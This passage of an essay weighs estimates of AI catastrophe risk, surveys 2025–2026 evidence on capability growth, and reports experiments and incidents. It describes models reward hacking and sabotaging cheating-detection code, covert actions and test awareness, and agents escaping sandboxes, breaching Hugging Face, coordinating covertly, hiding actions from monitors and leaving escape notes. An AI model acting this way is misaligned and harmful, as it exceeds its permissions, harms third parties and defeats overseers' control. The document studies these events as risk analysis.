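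One commenter on the study used coins to argue that the simple mean is the right one for placing bets. Suppose you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is worth taking, because it gains $5 on average. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, you would estimate your chance at 9% and turn the bet down.

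Bates chose the geometric mean of odds because it often works well for combining forecasts from different people. One forecaster who favours it cites two large evaluations in which it beat both the simple mean and the median. But those evaluations compared ways of pooling opinions on the same question. The simulated worlds are meant to be different possibilities, like the two biased coins, so the overall chance is the simple mean of the chances in each. Almost every respondent also put the risk above 1.6%, which makes that figure an odd summary of the group's opinion.

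The result also depends heavily on a few people who gave very low answers. When another commenter asked about extreme answers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each link, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Bates accepted this as an important limitation.

### Mixing people who disagree

Picking each link's answer from a different person causes another problem, which a commenter illustrated with two imaginary forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six links 10%, so her total is one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, so his total is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally would put the risk at 47%.

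If a computer mixes their answers, only one in 64 of the resulting forecasts uses Bjorn's number for every link, and the simple mean falls to 2.6%. Most of the forecasts combine some of Aida's optimistic numbers with some of Bjorn's pessimistic ones, a view neither of them holds.

People who are much more optimistic than others about all six links probably have some general reason for it, such as greater trust in institutions. So if Bjorn turned out to be wrong about the first link, we should also trust him less about the rest, but the simulation would still pick from his answers as often as before. Mixing answers this way would be reasonable if Aida and Bjorn disagreed about each link for unrelated reasons.

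Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own answers without mixing them with other people's. Mixing nearly halved the simple mean, from 17.3% to 9.65%, and lowered the geometric mean of odds from 2.3% to 1.6%. The simple mean without mixing is more than ten times the study's headline figure of 1.6%.

In reply, Bates said that an error of about 50% doesn't invalidate the result when the estimates differ by factors of ten or more. The correlations in the survey mostly involved the question about alignment. A shorter version of the model, which merged some closely related links, still produced many low-risk worlds. When Bates ran the method on the answers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, low-risk worlds again greatly outnumbered high-risk ones.

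These checks support the claim that the simulation produces many low-risk worlds, but they don't justify the 1.6% figure. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded the study one of the third prizes in a contest for essays on AI risk, though it noted that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Is there a safe world to discover?

Bates's better defence is that the average was not the main point. In discussing the study, Bates compared the situation to buying a house in an area where a careless electrician worked. A house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, while any other house has a 1% chance. If he wired one house in five, a buyer who knows nothing more faces an annual risk of about 11%. That is the right figure for pricing insurance, but the buyer should first find out who did the wiring, because the answer would be a reason either to sell the house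 or to stop worrying.

If AI risk is like this, research that reveals which kind of world we live in could be extremely valuable. But we can't tell from a single probability whether AI risk is like this. One person might say 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and that we could find out which. Another might say 50% because they think survival depends on political accidents that nobody can predict. Research could help the first person a great deal but the second hardly at all. The survey collected single numbers, so the simulated worlds reflect differences between respondents rather than each respondent's own uncertainty. Bates noted that some respondents had wanted to give more complicated answers and couldn't.

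The study's most useful result may be about containment. Bates compared simulated worlds with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35%. The estimates for incentives were similar in both groups, but the estimates for containment differed clearly. A world was much more likely to be in the low-risk group if an AI with some initial power had less than about a 50% chance of going on to disempower humanity.

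The link about deliberate misuse also separated the two groups. But a low number for that link means that people are likely to give the AI a catastrophic task, so those worlds count as low-risk only because the study excluded that kind of disaster. The study's summary gives the ease of alignment as the best early sign of a low-risk world, but its results section gives containment.

Containment stands out partly because the respondents disagreed about it so much. If all 42 had given it the same probability, it couldn't have separated the simulated worlds, even though changing that probability would have affected the total just as much. The result therefore shows which disagreement matters most among these respondents. But the same link also accounts for most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, who had very different backgrounds from the people in this survey.

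### Learning about a link and changing it

A link can have a large effect on the total and still be hard to learn about. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it, and looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer. The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that answering one of the best short-term questions would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one point.

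A link that has a large effect may also be hard to change. Reviewers disagree widely about feasibility, but safety researchers can't change what is technically possible. Reviewers disagree much less about the incentives to build dangerous systems, which a government could weaken by making developers pay for the damage they cause. The amount of disagreement about a link is therefore a poor guide to where action would help.

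With Carlsmith's numbers, an equal change in alignment difficulty or disempowerment has the same effect on the total. Suppose a research programme could lower alignment difficulty from 40% to 38%, and better computer security could lower disempowerment from 40% to 30% for the same money. The research would reduce the total risk by about 0.3 percentage points and the security by about 1.3, so the security would be the better buy. If the two reductions were swapped, the research would be. These reductions are invented, but someone choosing between real projects would need estimates like them, and the six probabilities don't provide any.

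The benefit of improving one link also depends on all the others. A measure that lowered the chance of disempowerment by ten percentage points would reduce the total risk by 1.3 points on Carlsmith's numbers, 4.6 points on Kokotajlo's and less than 0.14 points on Garfinkel's. Kokotajlo's figure is the highest because he thinks humanity is likely to reach the stage where the measure is needed. Two people who agree about how well a safety measure works could therefore disagree by a factor of 34 about how much it reduces the total risk.

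## Evidence on capability growth, incentives and misaligned objectives

Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that building advanced AI systems that can plan would be feasible by 2070. At the time, his standard example of a language model was GPT-3. Feasibility has since gained more evidence than any other step in his argument. There is also new evidence on the incentives to build such systems, and on whether training gives models goals that their developers don't want.

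### The length of task an AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon.

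The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task, but its chance reaches 95% only when the task is as short as 38 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

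*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year. It later corrected a mistake that had raised some of the recent values.

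The test can no longer measure the best models well. To find a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's tasks. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. Timing people on a month-long task means paying several professionals for a month each, and some of them will fail.

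Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls many of them extremely unrealistic and objects that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR accepts much of this criticism. All its tasks must be scorable by computer, few penalize mistakes, and none requires working with other people. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

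If METR's figures exaggerate horizons on real work by a constant factor, AI will reach any given horizon later, but the growth rate will be the same. If the true horizon were a tenth of METR's figure and doubled every four months, the delay would be about 13 months. Naam makes a more damaging claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he argues that real-work horizons are much shorter than METR's, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the gap between test results and useful work will keep widening. But four months is a short period, and Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest, hasn't released comparable data.

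### Capability indexes

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare models that took different tests. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, it later put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The faster pace therefore continued, but public models showed no clear second acceleration. Marcus similarly says that Mythos was not far off the index's trend, although it looked like a leap on METR's chart.

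In contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's internal data that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models.

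That number depends on how one calculates it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR explains the lower figure by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

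### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

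By November Anthropic had changed its position. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a share-sale filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic said that this model probably hadn't met it. The two statements are compatible, but the claim in the filing is partly a forecast.

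METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI's contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

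Employees report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models.

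A twelvefold gain for individuals could still only about double the overall speed, for example if AI sped up 55% of the work by that much and left the rest unchanged. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and waiting for experiments to run is an obvious candidate for the unchanged part. The employees may also be wrong about their gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of an earlier, fourfold claim. The test is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. The paper calls a gain that large very unlikely.

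Agents working alone have done less well in a public test. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so they would achieve about 4% with $10,000. The estimate for people is very uncertain, and the internal models behind METR's later findings may be much better at research.

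Some people think self-improvement has already begun. In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. In a 30 November essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

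A twofold speed-up does not by itself show that the process is self-sustaining, because each advance may also make the next one harder. Suppose each new generation of AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 but makes the next advance 1.2 times as hard. Each generation then takes 80% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 12 months, the tenth takes less than two. If each advance instead makes the next 1.6 times as hard, generations take longer and longer, even though AI is still speeding up research. METR's estimate is evidence about the first factor only. The second is harder to measure because researchers find out how hard an advance is only by making it.

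METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. That counts against Thorstad's slowdown starting soon, but not against it starting after several more doublings. METR isn't confident in the assessment, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't check the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this drawback, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

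### When superintelligence might arrive, and why the pace matters

Forecasters still disagree by decades about AI timelines. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Zvi thinks METR's findings show AI progress running several months ahead of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence.

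The 2050 date assumes that such an AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at only 40%. The definition requires the AI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Carlsmith's argument requires excellence only at some tasks that bring real power, so it could apply to a system that falls short of this definition. Dangerous systems could therefore arrive considerably earlier than 2050 even if the median forecast is right.

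Carlsmith's 65% looks low even under the slow forecast, because his deadline is 2070. But the pace also affects the later links. Suppose an agent that can handle eight-hour tasks causes an accident, and a government takes 18 months to pass a law in response. If horizons double every seven months, agents will be able to handle tasks of about 47 hours, or six working days, when the law takes effect. If they double every four months, agents will be able to handle tasks of 181 hours by then, more than a month of full-time work. Safety researchers face the same problem if companies replace a system before experiments on it are finished.

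Faster research could also produce safety techniques faster. That would help if AI sped up alignment work as much as capabilities work, but METR's doubling concerns well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. It may be harder for AI to speed up research on goals nobody knows how to specify.

### Revenue and the pressure to deploy

Carlsmith's main doubt about incentives was that companies might automate most work with narrow programs that don't plan. Commercial demand has since moved towards agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can plan and carry out a programming job over many steps. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $65 billion three months earlier. Claude writes more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own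 code. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026.

The companies have also made it expensive to slow down. CNA's *Anthropic sets modest $1 trillion IPO valuation target* reports that Anthropic has computing commitments of nearly $900 billion, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that rivals could gain an edge by developing models faster and that AI could advance too quickly for the company's safety measures. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a critic's list of the company's competitive moves, which includes the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", a belief that would give an AI company a safety argument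 for keeping up with its least careful rival.

Developers do sometimes give up money for safety. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei thinks it lost much of its lead as a result. But Carlsmith's incentives link concerns only whether there are strong reasons to build planning systems, and those reasons now look stronger than his 80% suggests. Raising feasibility to 90% and incentives to 95% alone would increase his original total from 5.1% to 8.4%. To reach a total like Soares's, he would also have to raise his estimates for the later links.

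### Experiments on misaligned objectives

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied how a small kind of cheating in training can spread. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appears to pass. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's training process where this cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

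The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce drives developers didn't intend, and that good behaviour in one setting may hide them.

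The researchers had made the problem more likely by teaching the model how to cheat and choosing tasks that rewarded cheating. They also found several effective remedies, one of which was simply to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated but mostly didn't pick up the other bad behaviour. A company that knows about the problem can therefore do something about it, which is closer to Garfinkel's view than to Soares's.

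In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce covert actions by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They tested for covert actions in more than 180 simulated situations and trained OpenAI models to recall and reason about explicit rules against such actions. After this training, the model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

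The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this impressive thirtyfold reduction came from models getting better at recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing them, and the researchers found that believing this made covert actions less likely, while not believing it made them more likely. Ofria's simulated organisms passed his test by behaving differently while he was measuring them, and a language model can do the same with much more understanding of its situation.

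Another experiment tested whether people could find a model's hidden bad objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scored its answers. For instance, the model was trained to predict that chocolate would raise a recipe's score, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

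These audits are more encouraging for developers, who have full access to their models, than for outsiders, who don't. But the researchers had deliberately planted the hidden objective, and it left traces in the training data. An objective that arose by accident might leave none. The model also wasn't clever enough to seriously hinder the teams searching for the objective.

### What developers find in their own systems

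OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal safety tests. An agent might exceed its permissions without having a misaligned final objective, either because it is strongly driven to finish its assigned task or because it misunderstood the permissions. But an AI system that treats limits as obstacles would be dangerous if it were much more capable, whatever its final goal.

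The decision to shelve it counts against Soares's expectation that developers will deploy systems that look unsafe, but it is one case, and the flaw was visible before release. OpenAI has since released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. It matters for Soares's argument whether developers in this position remove the cause of the behaviour or only train until they stop seeing it. Outsiders can't tell which they did from the fact that a later model passed.

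In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI systems that do safety research, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI can do much of this work, safety research might keep up with faster development, as Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith hope. But those ten failures had already been identified, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that worry Carlsmith most, whose failures nobody has noticed.

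Companies' overall risk ratings have mostly been low. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, and METR examined its report in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The ratings deserve some weight, especially where outsiders agree with them, but the reasoning behind them is sometimes poor. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

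By November the evaluators were closer to Anthropic's view of the danger, but not to its view of the trend. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A system can be rated low-risk because it has good objectives or because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, and only the first reason is likely to hold for its successors.

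### From present models to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think the good behaviour of chatbots is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a much more capable system will have options that no chatbot has. A sceptic could reply that if present behaviour predicts so little, sabotage in a laboratory and chocolate in recipes shouldn't frighten us much either. The sceptic is partly right, because we can't treat every failure as a sign of coming catastrophe while dismissing all good behaviour as a result of limited ability.

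No number of successes can show that ordinary training never produces unintended goals, but one clear failure is enough to refute that claim, and the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues do refute it. We can't infer from them how often training will produce such goals when developers are trying to prevent it. Carlsmith, who puts alignment difficulty at 40%, and Soares, who puts it at 95%, disagree about how often that will happen.

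Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good objectives if the system could have faked it. Suppose we think there is a 40% chance that an AI has bad objectives, and that an AI with good objectives would pass our tests 95% of the time. If an AI with bad objectives is too weak to recognise a test and would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of bad objectives to 12%. If it can recognise tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 39%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the finding about test awareness matters so much. Tests are most informative for weak systems, which are the least like a superintelligence.

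Carlsmith expects systems to improve gradually, so he can treat the behaviour of one generation as a reasonable guide to the next. This works only if developers can study each generation before they build on it, and if their methods for detecting deception improve at least as fast as the models' ability to deceive. The audits suggest that looking inside a model may help detection keep up, since a system that recognises a test can change its answers more easily than its internal workings. Faster development makes it harder to study each generation in time. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, its researchers have half as long to understand each advance before the next.

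## Evidence on power-seeking, human correction and permanent loss of control

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about the last three links of his argument: high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe. In 2021 Carlsmith had to rely largely on comparisons with other dangers, such as nuclear accidents and climate change, to argue about these links. AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in their tests in 2026, and companies and governments had to decide how to respond.

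### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They turned part of OpenAI's internal systems into an unauthorised message board and coordinated their work there. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

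No person ordered the attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and the company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind. Hugging Face reported no effect on its customers' other models and data.

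METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, while Hugging Face's investigators thought they were looking for reference solutions. On either account, they were trying to do well in the test by unauthorised means.

People could have stopped the agents sooner. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that it had early warning signs in the weeks before the breach and hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

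### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic had run 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations with its Claude models. An error had left some evaluations connected to the internet, and in a handful of cases the model attacked real organisations. It stole credentials and internal data from one, and used malicious software to steal credentials from another. Anthropic said the model had mistakenly believed these attacks were part of the tests.

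In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, dating from January, which Muncaster (2026) describes in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* as unauthorised access to third-party systems. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* explains that the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, so it couldn't complete the task. Anthropic's first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed the records of this case.

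Google and Meta have acknowledged incidents too. Both traced them to test environments that somebody had wrongly left connected to the internet.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state says the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. No court has ruled on these allegations, and the figure of more than 80 is not a count of successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

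"Losing control" also means something much milder in the lawsuit than in the three-link model. OpenAI's agents did things the company hadn't allowed, and it later stopped them. The third link requires people to be permanently unable to stop the AI.

### How far this is from a trillion dollars

Carlsmith's link about high-impact failures requires misaligned power-seeking to cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Many small incidents could add up to that. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. But even 50,000 incidents costing $1 million each would total $50 billion, a twentieth of the threshold. An average of $1 million is almost certainly too high, since some known cases are agents leaving messages for one another on other people's websites, much like spam.

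The link is also about deployed systems, while most of these agents were in tests. Carlsmith would rather see failures in testing, because developers have more control there and the system can usually do less harm. This is much less reassuring if the test environment turns out to be connected to the internet. His category of unintentional deployment covers such cases, and the 2026 breaches look like small, temporary examples.

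None of this evidence shows that this link in the causal chain has occurred. The incidents are better evidence on the earlier question of whether capable agents will cross boundaries when doing so is useful.

### Power-seeking, or trying too hard

*The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, an opinion piece published by ITPro, argues that the agents were following their instructions, and that the lesson for businesses is to set up their systems correctly. The companies' own reports put much of the blame on small operational mistakes and on difficult or even impossible tasks that led agents to "cheat".

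This explanation fits Anthropic's cases fairly well. Carlsmith would call it incompetence when a model attacks a real company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise, and a more capable model might make that mistake less often. The explanation fits the Hugging Face attack badly, because OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions designed to contain them, and OpenAI attributes the attack to misaligned behaviour.

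But an agent can seek power because it is pursuing a task over-zealously. In July the agents gained access to other people's computers because it helped them towards a good test result, much as we would expect from Omohundro's example of a chess robot.

This would be dangerous on Carlsmith's scale if a system tried to keep its access after the task was over. The closest thing to evidence of that is a Reuters report, quoted in the ITPro piece, that an agent left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. ITPro's columnist suggests that the agent may simply have been updating a notes file, as its task allowed. The instructions would be worrying either way, because later agents could use them. Still, leaving a note falls far short of having a lasting plan to gain power.

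Whether an agent benefits from keeping stolen access depends heavily on how long its goal lasts. An agent whose objective ends with the test has no use for the access the next day, but one with the same habits and a year-long assignment, such as increasing a company's profits, would have reasons to keep it and to avoid getting caught. Companies are working hard to build agents that can handle longer assignments.

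These agents were a poor test of Garfinkel's view. The main model in the July attack was an internal research model with reduced safeguards, so the attack doesn't show what happens when developers consistently penalise agents for crossing boundaries. But the incidents do count against the hope that people will have to deliberately try to produce agents that behave like this, since OpenAI got hundreds of them by giving agents a difficult exam in a sandbox with security gaps.

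### What people did next

OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" in its account of 26 August. The company promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter restrictions on internet access and more monitoring. It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

On 20 September, after this first round of improvements, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

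OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

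METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

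US lawmakers also reacted, and on 23 September they proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new federal department to police the industry (described by the journalist Barrett, 2026, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Six days later, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but isn't binding. Employees of AI companies issued public warnings, including an open letter.

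California's lawsuit could have more force, although the penalties it seeks look small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court might count violations differently, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

On 30 November Anthropic announced it would delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on the same day OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems can surpass human intelligence. They argued that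 even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions.

### Two readings of the response

Soares and Carlsmith debated in 2021 whether people would respond well to warning shots. The events since July are a partial test, and each side can find support in them.

An optimist can say that the warning came early and that the agents did little lasting damage, as far as anyone has reported. The company responsible gave up training time, started to fix its defences and told other organisations what had happened. Anthropic looked for breaches of its own after a rival's disclosure, and found them. It has since moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to security and safety, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Carlsmith expected corrections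 of this sort, in which an incident changes products, laws and industry practice together. The heads of leading AI companies have also asked for legal limits on their own work, which few people would have predicted in 2021.

A pessimist can answer that the main pause lasted 11 days, and that OpenAI needed it because its first set of repairs had failed. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during its delay. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, six weeks is only about a third of a doubling. The delay also came less than two weeks after the company listed its shares. In February, Anthropic had already withdrawn its pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

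The warning shot did not prompt every call for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. His November essay is more detailed, proposing outside evaluators inside companies and government power to block unsafe models. But he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

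His essay suggests that the law might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to develop their successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. This gap supports the pessimists' account of competition. A company that waits alone loses ground to rivals that carry on, and OpenAI said that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies therefore want rules that bind everyone. Such rules depend on governments, which by early December had produced bills, a lawsuit and a nonbinding agreement.

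I think the pessimists' reading fits better, but only slightly, because laws usually take longer than five months and an optimist should also have expected mostly voluntary measures by now. Suppose someone started at 50–50 and thought a response this weak was 80% likely if people are bad at heeding warnings and 50% likely if they are good at it. They should now give the pessimists' reading a probability of about 62%.

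The events also don't test Soares's claim that AI will go quickly from being able to cause trillion-dollar damage to being able to kill everyone. The 2026 agents couldn't yet cause trillion-dollar damage, so a warning from them doesn't show that people will get another one after AI can do that much damage but before it can kill everyone.

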